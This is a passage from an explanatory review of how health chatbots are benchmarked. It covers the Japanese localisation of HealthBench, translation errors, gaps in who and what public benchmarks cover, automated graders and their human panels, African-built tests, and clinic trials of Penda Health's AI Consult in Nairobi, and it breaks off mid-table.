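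The study also covers only the 34 consensus criteria, which apply to many conversations. It leaves out the criteria that physicians wrote for individual conversations, which are most likely to contain a local telephone number, drug or guideline.

### From translation to localisation

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 HealthBench conversations into Japanese, then had the same model answer them. An automated grader scored the answers against the original English criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446, compared with 0.479 in English. In one answer, it advised a person with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes to eat fish, tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The grader marked a criterion about protein as not met, partly because the answer did not mention foods such as Greek yogurt and cottage cheese.

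Another AI model classified 82% of the conversations as usable in Japan without changes, but only 39% of the rubrics. No Japanese physician checked these classifications, so they are a rough guide to the size of the problem.

*JHealthBench-L* followed in November 2026, from a team that overlapped with the earlier one. It is a localised benchmark, meaning its developers translated the text and adapted the medical content to Japanese care. They started with 80 HealthBench conversations with patients or other lay users. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 searched Japanese guidelines and official sources and drafted changes. One specialist went through each conversation and accepted, rewrote or deleted every proposed change. Two other physicians then reviewed the result, and the authors, led by the physicians among them, settled the remaining disputes. After they dropped one conversation, which asked for a translation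 into French, the benchmark had 79 conversations and 1,022 criteria.

The team also kept a plain machine translation of the same conversations and rubrics. They scored 18 models on both versions, using three answers from each model to each conversation. In 44 of the 79 conversations, localisation left the user's messages unchanged, so they could grade the same answers under both rubrics.

### An ambulance in Brazil

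One of those 44 conversations, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, is about chest pain. One criterion gave 9 points for telling the user to call an ambulance on a Brazilian emergency number. In the translated version the user writes in Japanese, so most answers sensibly gave the Japanese number, 119. None of the 54 answers met the translated criterion. Once the criterion required 119, 48 of them met it. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but did not give the number.

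In the invented rubric above, losing those 9 points would cut a score from 0.75 to 0.30. With the real rubric, an answer by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 on the translated version and 0.84 on the localised version, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed.

The criterion was good advice for someone in Brazil. It became wrong when translation in effect moved the patient to Japan, because it still relied on Brazil's ambulance service. This limits what an international panel can do for any one country. Doctors who know Brazil or Kenya can write sound rubrics for patients there, but those rubrics don't add up to a benchmark for Japan.

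### Stable rankings and unstable verdicts

The chest-pain case is extreme. To measure the usual effect, Hisada and colleagues counted how often the verdict changed when the grader judged the same answer under both rubrics. Some verdicts would change anyway because automated graders are not perfectly consistent. The grader changed 17.7% of its verdicts on criteria whose text localisation had modified, compared with 7.3% on criteria left alone.

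Even the second figure combines several effects, and the content of the criteria affects verdicts much more than their wording. When GPT-5.5 had only reworded the Japanese, 10.7% of verdicts changed, which is not far above the rate from re-grading. When it had adapted a criterion's content to Japan, 25.5% changed.

The models' ranking hardly moved. The researchers compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It is calculated from pairs:

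tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Eighteen models form 153 pairs. The result of 0.817 would follow if 139 pairs kept their order and 14 swapped. The average score rose only from 0.424 to 0.451.

Many wrong verdicts can leave a ranking unchanged if they affect all models alike. If every model fails a criterion because it requires a Brazilian telephone number, all their scores fall but their order stays the same. Some errors also cancel out within a conversation. A hospital could therefore often rely on the translated benchmark to choose the better of two models. It would learn much less about whether either model gives safe advice in Japan, because the translated rubric withholds credit for correct advice and penalises some answers for departing from foreign rules. Once the team had adapted criteria to Japan, the rate at which answers triggered penalties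 on them fell by 7.1 percentage points.

The errors affected some models more than others. With localisation, the scores of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol rose by 0.071 to 0.078, while the score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell by 0.021. Translation had therefore made the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it was.

Some of the change has nothing to do with Japan. Roughly a third of the 67 items that reviewers flagged had faults already in HealthBench. One criterion, for instance, deducted 8 points for explaining what to do when the emergency services arrive, which is plainly good advice. The localised version repaired these faults, which the translated version had kept. Hisada and colleagues therefore analysed the Japan-specific changes separately, though they relied on two language models to sort the changes by type.

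### Eight physicians for a whole country

The localisation depends on eight Japanese physicians. Five made the first decisions, each for 10 to 20 conversations, so one doctor's idea of good practice could shape up to a quarter of the benchmark. Most were specialists, in fields such as cardiology, neurology and obstetrics. The project involved no patients, although all the conversations are with patients or other lay people.

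Both reviewers approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. This figure may be inflated, because a colleague had already checked the text and the reviewers may have tended to accept what they saw. Their verdicts on models' answers are more informative. Two physicians agreed on 75.6% of these, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.51. This is higher than the rough figure of 0.36 for HealthBench's international panel, but the criteria and answers were different, so it does not show that doctors from one country agree more.

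Localisation thus removed one composition error, foreign rules for Japanese patients, but relied on a much smaller panel. This was probably worthwhile, because a doctor does not need to be typical of the profession to know that the Japanese emergency number is 119. The choice of panel matters more where the physicians used clinical judgement. In the sertraline rubric, they resolved the contradiction by changing the 7-point reward for split dosing to a 10-point penalty, and another group might have chosen differently.

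A second team could test this by localising the same 79 conversations independently. This would not be expensive, since the first project paid its physicians about 860,000 yen in total, or 11,000 yen per conversation, for roughly an hour of work on each.

### What better translation can and cannot correct

In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower problem, errors in the translation itself. They took 1,000 English examples from nine medical datasets, including exam questions and open questions, and machine-translated them into eight other languages. Twenty-three physicians and medical experts took part. Two experts fluent in English and the target language checked each translation, and the researchers then compared models' results on the machine translations and the corrected versions.

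The experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 on average for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but results still changed after they made corrections. On multiple-choice questions and tests of whether one statement follows from another, the average change in accuracy was 4.9 percentage points in Thai, 3.8 in Swahili and 5.8 in Zulu, larger than in any of the other languages. In Zulu the experts had altered only about 1% of the words. Scores rose in some combinations of language and dataset and fell in others. The averages count only the size of each change, so random variation would make them larger than zero even if the corrections had no effect.

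Translation errors can thus make a model look better or worse than it is, and the risk seems greatest in languages with little digital text. But even a flawless translation would not have fixed the chest-pain criterion, because it would still have contained a Brazilian emergency number. The experts in *HealMed* checked whether a question kept its meaning, while those in Japan also checked whether its correct answer had changed.

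A country can avoid both problems by writing its own benchmark. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes 2,500 cases that 141 physicians in China wrote or adapted from local practice, each with 30 criteria. The benchmark has no foreign emergency numbers, but it needed far more doctors than the Japanese project. Local authorship also does not guarantee realistic standards. When other physicians in China wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, the answers met only 34% of the criteria on average. This may be because doctors write shorter answers than models, or because the rubrics require more than a doctor would normally say.

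### How automated graders inherit a panel's blind spots

Nearly all of this research depends on automated graders. The comparison of 18 models in Japan required 110,808 verdicts. Researchers usually justify a grader by showing that it agrees with human experts, so its credibility depends on a panel that readers of the final scores may never hear about.

Those panels are often tiny. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used automated graders in medicine. Thirteen had no human experts check the grader, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six studies used a grader from OpenAI's GPT family, and 27 of these used no other kind. At most one study tested whether graders were fair across patient groups. The review reports one such study in its results but gives the number as zero in its recommendations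 for future research.

Li and colleagues worry about what they call shared ignorance. If a grader and the model it grades learned from similar text, they may have the same gaps in knowledge, and the grader will then approve the model's mistakes. A grader from another model family may help, but not if the gap is in the human panel's knowledge, because researchers use the panel's verdicts to choose the grader.

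An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that a panel of city doctors gives 1,000 verdicts on a model's answers. In 30 cases the answer recommends a scan that rural patients cannot get, and the doctors, who have never worked without a scanner, mark it as acceptable. Grader A recognises all 30 errors and grader B recognises none. In the other 970 cases, both agree with the panel 90% of the time, which is 873 verdicts. Their agreement with the panel is then:

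- Grader A: 873/1,000 = 87.3%
- Grader B: (873 + 30)/1,000 = 90.3%

The developers would choose grader B because it shares the panel's blind spot. They might then use it to score a hundred thousand answers, which would make the margins of error very small. If they also trained a model on its scores, the training would reward the same mistake.

Some researchers train the grader on a panel's verdicts. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on more than 52,000 examples labelled by physicians and used it as a second grader alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Such training can teach a grader what local doctors expect and what they tend to overlook.

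High agreement with experts can be misleading in another way. The main grader in the Japanese study was Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.851 against the physicians' final verdicts, which Hisada and colleagues used after the team had settled disagreements. That score isn't directly comparable with the 0.756 that two individual physicians scored against each other. Against the same final verdicts, the first and second physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898. Those scores are inflated because the physicians' own opinions went into the verdicts, so it is fair to conclude that the grader was roughly as good as one of the doctors. The comparison also can't detect errors that all the doctors missed.

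In HealthBench, too, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. That supports substituting it for a physician from that panel. But without knowing each physician's country, nobody can check whether it agrees equally well with doctors from Nigeria and the United States.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that automated graders often agreed moderately to strongly with experts, but that agreement varied a great deal between tasks. It may also vary between languages. In *HealMed*, medical experts and an automated grader scored the same 45 answers in each of three languages. On a measure where 1 means identical scores, their agreement was 0.77 in Thai, 0.56 in Chinese and only 0.11 in Japanese, where the grader's marks were 0.76 points lower than the experts' on a five-point scale. The Japanese experts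 gave nearly every answer a high mark, which makes strong agreement harder to achieve, and they may have been generous. *HealMed* did not make this comparison in Swahili or Zulu, the two languages in which the tested models did worst.

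## Whose health questions the public benchmarks contain

A benchmark whose questions are unlike the ones patients ask is flawed even if its graders are good. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) counted what six public benchmarks contain. The four researchers, all at Apple, started with 20,034 questions, removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals and kept 18,707 from consumers.

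The six collections have little in common. HealthSearchQA and MashQA consist of short queries like those people type into a search engine. HealthSearchQA supplied most of the questions in the first Med-PaLM test. MedRedQA has long posts from an online forum where people describe their problems to doctors. HealthBench contributed 3,692 questions. The 3,271 prompts in the last two collections come from only 857 synthetic case studies, each of which became three or five prompts. The case studies include the sleep and exercise data that a Fitbit wristband records.

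### Sixteen fields for each question

Rajkomar and colleagues described every question with a 16-field profile. Some fields cover context, such as the patient's age group, the language, and whether the question includes laboratory results. Others cover the medical topic, what the person wants, and how urgent the matter seems. Suppose a woman writes that her 78-year-old mother gets dizzy from her blood pressure tablets, and asks whether her mother should stop taking them. The profile would record a patient over 65, everyday language, a topic in heart and circulation, and probably a question about medication. Each question gets only one main purpose, so this one would not also count as managing a chronic condition.

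The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to tag the four text collections and simple rules to tag the Fitbit prompts. The rules at first labelled all 1,750 fitness prompts as involving obesity and breathing problems, so the researchers dropped the condition tags for the Fitbit prompts.

To check GPT-5.2's tags, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tagged the HealthBench questions with the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90% of tags on average, with a chance-corrected agreement score of 0.77. Two physicians then reviewed 80 of these questions and found the tags reasonable in 97% of cases.

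The physicians judged only urgency, purpose and topic, so none of them checked the age tags, although the two models agreed on those 98.6% of the time. The 97% figure covers only tags on which both models agreed. Where the models differed, the physicians favoured GPT-5.2's tag in 45 judgments and Claude's in 38, and had no preference in nine. Allowing for these disagreements, the researchers estimated overall accuracy at about 90%. That is accurate enough to find large gaps, but a category that appears to have 5% of the questions could really have 4% or 7%.

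### What the benchmarks lack

Patients over 65 appear in 4.6% of the questions and children in 6.4%, although the researchers say these two groups make up over half of clinical encounters. Malaria appears in 39 questions (0.21%) and tuberculosis in 25 (0.13%), while COVID-19 appears in 365. The main purpose is managing a chronic condition in 5.5% of questions and prevention in 2.7%. Only 0.6% include text copied from a medical record. Suicidal thoughts appear in 73 questions and self-harm in 36, together less than 0.7%.

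These totals hide large differences between the collections:

| Collection | Questions | Patient 65 or over | Patient a child | Managing a condition | Medication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthSearchQA | 3,173 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| MashQA | 3,490 | 0.4% | 5.2% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| MedRedQA | 5,081 | 2.3% | 11.2% | 11.0% | 12.0% |
| HealthBench | 3,692 | 1.9% | 10.1% | 8.0% | 19.7% |
| Fitbit (both) | 3,271 | 20.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
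| All | 18,707 | 4.6% | 6.4% | 5.5% | 9.0% |

The bottom row pools all six collections, so its figures depend on how many questions each one has. Developers do not normally report a single score across the six, so someone reading a HealthBench score needs the HealthBench row.

The Fitbit prompts also make older adults look better represented than they are. They account for 659 of the 861 questions about people over 65, and those 659 come from 189 cases. All of the cases are about sleep or fitness, so they cannot show whether a model gives an 80-year-old safe advice about a fall or a new medicine. In the other four collections, 202 of 15,436 questions (1.3%) are identifiably about someone over 65.

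### Older people the tags cannot identify

The profile counts a patient as older only if the question reveals it, and puts everyone else under "adult" unless something suggests a child. The typical HealthSearchQA query is seven words long and seldom has room for an age, so a 75-year-old who asks about heartburn counts as "adult". The true share of questions from older people is therefore probably higher than 4.6%.

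Questions that omit the patient's age are unlikely to explain the whole shortage of older patients. MedRedQA's posts are typically about 150 words long and give plenty of personal detail, yet only 2.3% are identifiably about someone over 65. The collection has few older patients, perhaps because of who uses online forums.

The undercount is a serious flaw in an estimate of who wrote the questions, but it matters much less for judging whether a benchmark tests advice for older people. This is because a model can't adjust a dose for age when the question doesn't indicate how old the patient is. At most, such a question tests whether the model asks.

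### Clinic visits or chatbot conversations

The study found that 5.5% of benchmark questions were about managing a chronic condition, compared with 39% of US office visits made mainly for one. The 39% figure comes from *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits, 2018* (2021), a survey report by the US National Center for Health Statistics. The survey covered physicians in office practices but not those in community health centres, and only 35.2% of the eligible physicians took part.

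The two percentages measure different things. A visit counts as chronic if the patient comes mainly about a condition that began at least three months earlier, regardless of whether the doctor changes a prescription or explains a blood test. Rajkomar and colleagues counted questions about medication (9.0%) and test results (4.8%) separately. Adding both to the 5.5% gives 19.4%, which is too high because some of the medication and test questions concern short illnesses. The share of chronic-condition questions in the benchmarks is therefore between a seventh and a half of the share of chronic visits in clinics.

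Clinic visits may also be the wrong target population for a public chatbot. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's chatbot in January 2026. General health information accounted for 40.7%, symptoms for 10.9%, and questions about conditions and their care for 8.0%. This last category includes medication, so the fairest comparison is with the benchmarks' combined share for condition management and medication, which is larger at 14.5%.

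*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) applied the same categories to 15,555 ChatGPT conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Questions about conditions and care made up 12.1% to 15.7%, depending on the country, close to the benchmarks' 14.5%.

Both studies of chatbot use probably undercount chronic illness. The Copilot classifier labelled ambiguous questions as general information, so it would not count a diabetic who asked about metformin's side effects without mentioning diabetes. The ChatGPT users were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing site, and only 36 of those in India and 21 in Pakistan were over 35. Even so, the true share for chatbots seems very unlikely to be anywhere near 39%.

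The choice of target also changes how many older people a benchmark should include. A group's share of visits or users is:

share = (group's share of the population × group's rate) / overall rate

NCHS reports 550 visits a year per 100 people aged 65 and over, and 267 per 100 people of all ages. Older people were about 16% of the US population in 2018, so they made about 0.16 × 550/267 = 33% of visits. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 17% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, compared with 34% of all adults. If older people are about 23% of adults, they make up 0.23 × 17/34 = 11.5% of these users. The benchmarks have too few older people compared with either their share of visits or their share of chatbot users, but the shortage is much smaller when compared with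 chatbot users.

Surveys of adult users leave out children, so children need a different calculation. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that one in seven conversations about symptoms or conditions concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an ageing parent. A benchmark matched only to users' ages would miss these patients.

Other gaps look larger or smaller depending on whether testers count people or conversations. The benchmarks' shortage of medical documents looks severe when counting people. In a US poll by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), 41% of those who had used AI for health said they had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or a doctor's notes. When counting conversations, explanations of laboratory or imaging results made up only about 1.4% of Copilot's health conversations, compared with 3.5% of the benchmark questions. Someone who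 uploads one blood test and asks 40 other questions is included in the poll's 41% but adds only one such conversation to the logs.

Benchmark conversations also tend to be shorter than real ones. For *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 real English-language health conversations with chatbots and found that users sent more than one message in 45% of them. Only 8.1% of the questions in the six pooled benchmarks have more than one turn, compared with 40.6% in HealthBench, which was designed to test conversation.

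Rajkomar and colleagues also use two different standards. They compare coverage of chronic care with US office visits, but coverage of malaria and tuberculosis with the more than 1.8 million deaths the two diseases cause worldwide each year. Both comparisons are reasonable, but no single benchmark could satisfy both. American clinics see almost no malaria, so a benchmark that matched their visits would include very little of it, and one that matched worldwide deaths would suit those clinics badly.

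Real conversations are the better starting point for testing a chatbot open to everyone, because they show what people ask a machine. They are a poor guide for a hospital that plans to offer a chatbot to all its patients, many of whom have never used one. If the test questions matched current users exactly, the fewest would come from the older patients the hospital is about to add.

How often people ask a type of health question is also a poor guide to how dangerous the answers are. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the safety of ChatGPT's answers. It rated 33% to 48% of conversations about symptoms or conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those seeking general information. The ratings came from a language model, and each conversation received the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. Still, a difference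 this large suggests that a benchmark full of general questions would make a chatbot look safer than it is.

### Small shares and small numbers

Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a lack of evidence on the neglected questions, not that models perform worse on them. But they overstate how much is missing when they write that the benchmarks provide no evidence for these categories, because even a category with a small share of the questions can have enough for a separate score.

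The public benchmarks contain 1,037 questions about managing a condition. If testers scored these separately from the rest, the margin of error would be at most about 3 percentage points. HealthBench alone has 297, enough for a margin of about 6 points. Developers could therefore report results for chronic care now, without writing new questions, although the existing ones might be too easy or too unlike real questions.

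Suicide and self-harm are different. Of the 73 questions that mention suicidal thoughts, 62 are in MedRedQA, as are 31 of the 36 that mention self-harm. HealthBench has nine and five, so 14 at most. Suppose a model handles all 14 well. The highest failure rate f that is still plausible at the usual 5% level satisfies

(1 − f)¹⁴ = 0.05, which gives f = 19%

A model could therefore get a perfect result and still fail in almost one such case in five. There is even less evidence on longer exchanges, where a person's distress may only become clear after several messages. Across all six collections, at most five of these questions come from conversations with more than one turn.

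Testers need to oversample crises, such as conversations with suicidal users, even if they are rare in practice, and report those results separately. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day. If one in a thousand of them were suicidal, that would be more than 40,000 people a day. Testers also need to oversample malaria and tuberculosis, and report those results separately, in any benchmark for countries where these diseases are common.

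### A profile published with every benchmark

Rajkomar and colleagues propose that every health benchmark come with a standard profile of its questions. They base this on CONSORT, the guideline for reporting randomised trials, which asks researchers to describe who took part. Readers can then see, for example, that no one over 75 took a drug, without the trial having to prove that it works differently in older people. The benchmark profile would cover medical topics, what people want, how much context they give, how serious the cases are, and whether the questions include data such as scans or blood tests. They have released free software that produces the profile automatically, and they suggest that journal editors and specialists agree on a common standard.

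A hospital could run the same software on anonymised messages from its own patients and compare the two profiles. If a third of its messages were about managing long-term illness, it would see that HealthBench, at 8%, has too few of these questions for its purposes. It could then ask the developer for separate results on them and reweight the overall score to match its own mix of questions. A clinic for older people would see that only 70 HealthBench questions are identifiably about patients over 65. A score of 80% on those would have a margin of error of about 9 points, which might persuade the clinic to run its own test first.

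A regulator could compare the profile with the developer's claims. If a company described its chatbot as suitable for families but had tested it on almost no questions about children, the regulator could ask for more evidence or a narrower claim. The profile would not set a minimum, so someone would still have to decide how many questions about children are enough.

The profile also would not show whether the marking is sound. The HealthBench conversation that required a Brazilian emergency number would have nearly the same profile before and after Japanese doctors corrected its rubric. The 16 fields leave out the patient's sex, ethnicity and income, so even a detailed profile would not show that a benchmark had no poor patients. Separate percentages for age and illness do not show how the two combine. A benchmark could include many older people and many questions about medication, but none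 about an older person who takes six medicines.

Developers could also easily fill a gap by generating hundreds of similar questions. The Fitbit prompts already have this effect unintentionally, since 189 invented cases supply three-quarters of the questions about older adults. A profile would be harder to inflate if developers also had to report how many different patients the questions describe and how many of those patients are real.

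## Tests written and graded in African health systems

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) asked community health workers in Rwanda to submit questions from their work. These workers give basic care after a short training. Of the 5,609 questions that passed a quality check, 20% concerned malaria, which appears in about 0.2% of the consumer questions in the public benchmarks.

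Two other teams have built tests from African practice. Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues (2024) collected exam and consumer questions from several countries for *AfriMed-QA*. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) worked with nurses in Kenya for *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*. The tests differ in who wrote the cases and who judged the answers.

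| Test | Who wrote the cases | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA | 621 professors, clinicians, trainees and lay people in 16 countries | An answer key, plus 58 clinicians and 321 lay people |
| Kenyan vignettes | 145 nurses in three counties | Six family physicians |
| Rwandan questions | 101 community health workers in four districts | Six senior doctors |

### AfriMed-QA and its gap with US exams

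AfriMed-QA has 15,275 questions in 32 specialties: 4,039 multiple-choice questions, 1,236 that need a short written answer, and 10,000 consumer queries. Olatunji and colleagues told clinicians to write about African healthcare and to avoid US exam guides. For the consumer queries, the team turned 472 conditions and complaints common in African communities into prompts, such as a roommate with stomach pain who thinks he has an ulcer. Contributors responded to these prompts with questions they might ask a local doctor.

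Nigeria supplied half of the questions, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana together supplied 92%. Three of the 16 countries (the Philippines, the United States and Australia) are not in Africa, but they supplied only 369 questions. All the questions are in English, so French-speaking countries such as Senegal are missing.

The main comparison used 3,910 multiple-choice questions from medical school professors. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of the 30 models, answered 79.3% of them correctly, compared with 88.1% of the US exam questions in MedQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 5.6 percentage points. Of the 29 models with both scores, 21 did worse on the African questions and eight did better, and the average gap was 2.1 points. These models are now obsolete, but the reasons for the gap still matter to anyone building such a test.

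Part of it has nothing to do with Africa. MedQA offers four options per question, whereas most AfriMed-QA questions offer five, which makes guessing harder. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest among m options, then

score = k + (1 − k)/m

By this formula, a model that scores 50% on MedQA answers a third of the questions without guessing, and would score 46.7% with five options. That 3.3-point drop is larger than the gap for most models that scored around 50%. For GPT-4o, the extra option explains less than one point of the 8.9-point gap.

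The mix of countries explains more of GPT-4o's gap:

| Country | Professors' questions | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 1,495 | 82% |
| Nigeria | 1,452 | 73% |
| Kenya | 562 | 87% |
| Malawi | 347 | 85% |
| South Africa | 54 | 70% |

GPT-4o did almost as well on the Kenyan questions as on the US exam. Without Nigeria, its average would be about 83% and the gap about five points. But the specialties covered differed by country. The Nigerian questions included 243 on pathology, the Kenyan questions included none, and all 54 South African questions were on paediatrics. Olatunji and colleagues suspect that specialty explains much of the difference between countries, since models did worse in pathology and paediatrics. A single "African" score therefore depends heavily on which professors took part.

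There is only weak evidence that this is because models trained mostly on Western text lack local knowledge. Models did better on questions that named an African place than on those that did not, perhaps because trainees wrote most of those naming a place and made them easier. Clinicians also rated GPT-4o's answers and how much African expertise each question required. The answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for correctness on questions that required at least some of this expertise, and 4.72 across all questions.

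Lay raters gave every model at least 3.9 out of 5 for relevance, but no model reached 2 for reflecting the African context. Some questions may not have needed local detail, so the low scores for context do not necessarily mean that the advice was unsuited to the local setting.

### Kenyan nurses' cases

Mwaniki and colleagues started with 7,606 scenarios that nurses had written in workshops or submitted afterward. Fifty-one Kenyan doctors discarded the unsuitable ones and answered the rest by hand, as if advising a nurse. After quality checks, 5,107 scenarios with answers remained. The researchers sorted them into 12 areas of nursing competence, such as child health, mental health and surgical care, and randomly selected up to 46 from each, for a total of 507.

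Five models answered the same vignettes: GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini-2.5-Flash and MedGemma from Google, and DeepSeek-R1. Six family physicians with 10 to 16 years of practice in Kenya then scored all the answers in pairs, without being told who had written them. They used 11 scales from 1 to 5, with 5 always the best score. When two raters differed by one point, the lower score counted.

The table shows five of the 11 scales. The intervals are calculated from the published standard deviations and the 492 doctors' answers that the panel scored.

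| Quality | Doctors' mean (95% interval) | Models' means, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Follows medical guidelines | 2.86 (2.80–2.92) | 4.25–4.72 |
| Understands the question | 2.99 (2.94–3.04) | 4.32–4.74 |
| Leaves out nothing critical | 2.58 (2.50–2.66) | 4.16–4.68 |
| Any harm would be minor | 3.16 (3.07–3.25) | 4.29–4.68 |
| Harm is unlikely | 3.68 (3.59–3.77) | 4.54–4.81 |

The strongest model, o3, scored 4.86 (4.83–4.89) on fit with local culture and resources, compared with 4.33 (4.25–4.41) for the doctors. Doctors and models scored about the same on avoiding irrelevant content and demographic bias.

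These gaps are far too large to be due to the choice of vignettes, but the doctors and the models did different tasks. The doctors' median answer was 100 words long, while the models' medians ran from 377 to 1,015 words. A longer answer has room for more of the warnings the panel had in mind, and a doctor writing to a trained nurse can reasonably leave some out. The models were also prompted to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, while more than half of the doctors had less than a year of experience. Mwaniki and colleagues warn that the doctors' lower scores may reflect practical advice suited to scarce resources, and that the raters may have guessed which answers came from a model.

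Researchers could easily test whether the length of the answers affected their scores. They could limit the models to 100 words, or ask the doctors to type a full management plan, and then have the same panel score the new answers.

The raters also often disagreed. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 across the scales for the doctors' answers and was lower for most models. As with the Med-PaLM raters, the values are low partly because nearly all the marks were the same. The intervals in the table do not account for how the results might change with a different panel of raters or a different group of doctors.

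The sample also does not match a clinic's workload. Neonatal care and adult health each contributed 46 vignettes, regardless of how often nurses see such cases. Mwaniki and colleagues did not have the caseload weights needed to correct for this oversampling, and they judged the numbers in each area too small for reliable separate results.

About a third of the original scenarios were excluded before sampling began. The doctors rejected many as incomplete, although real requests for help are often incomplete too. The team also removed 231 poor or unfinished answers by doctors, which made the doctors look better.

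### Spoken questions in Rwanda

The Rwandan health workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda on a phone app over three weeks. Speech recognition software transcribed them, nurses rejected about a fifth, and linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations. The health workers could use their own words, though a one-day course had taught them to include the patient's age, history and symptoms. The head of the national programme had recommended these workers, so they may have been more capable than most.

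Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five models answered the questions. Six doctors scored the answers to a random subset of 524 questions on 11 scales much like those used in Kenya. Two raters scored each answer separately, then met to settle any difference of more than one point. Rutunda and colleagues dropped the 18 questions on which the raters could not settle their differences, leaving 506.

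In English, Google's Gemini-2 averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o averaged 4.53. Gemini-2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average, and by 0.38 to 1.10 points on individual scales. All five models did better than the local clinicians, whose answers were again shorter and lost marks for omissions.

The panel judged 105 of the questions entirely in Kinyarwanda. On these, four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English, but still higher than the clinicians. The fifth, Meditron-70B, produced unusable text. The English results came from different questions, so chance may account for some of the drop.

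Mwaniki and colleagues reasonably present the Kenyan and Rwandan results together as evidence from two countries. But the two studies share six authors, use similar rubrics, and compare short answers from clinicians with long ones from models. If the rubrics give too much credit for length, the results from both countries are affected.

Human grading was also expensive. The Rwandan raters received $9.17 per assessment, while a model's answer cost less than half a cent. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question per working day, checking the answers would cost over $13 million a year even at a tenth of that fee. They recommend developing automated graders, which would need checking against local doctors.

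### An AI assistant in Nairobi's clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice tested what happens when a clinician reads a model's advice and then treats a patient, which the vignette studies cannot show. Its patients include many people from informal settlements, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, a study of how its staff took up the model-based tool. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care.

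Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the clinician fills it in. A green light means no concern, a yellow one offers advice, and a red one interrupts with a warning that the clinician must acknowledge but can overrule.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics. Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. The panel found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) with AI Consult.

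But the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write better notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More than 60% of patients did not respond to the calls.

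OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and chose the physicians who graded the notes. Korom and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grade the notes. Its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. GPT-4.1 may have graded more consistently than the physicians, or it may have been biased towards notes that followed a related model's advice.

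Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured patient outcomes in a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics and analysed 9,347 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failure.

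Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times the odds without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult reduces treatment failure.

It may seem odd that the raw figures slightly favour the control group while the adjusted ones favour AI Consult. The likely reason is that the two groups had different mixes of clinics. The Zimmerman clinic, for instance, supplied 23% of the AI patients but 9% of the controls. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

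| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
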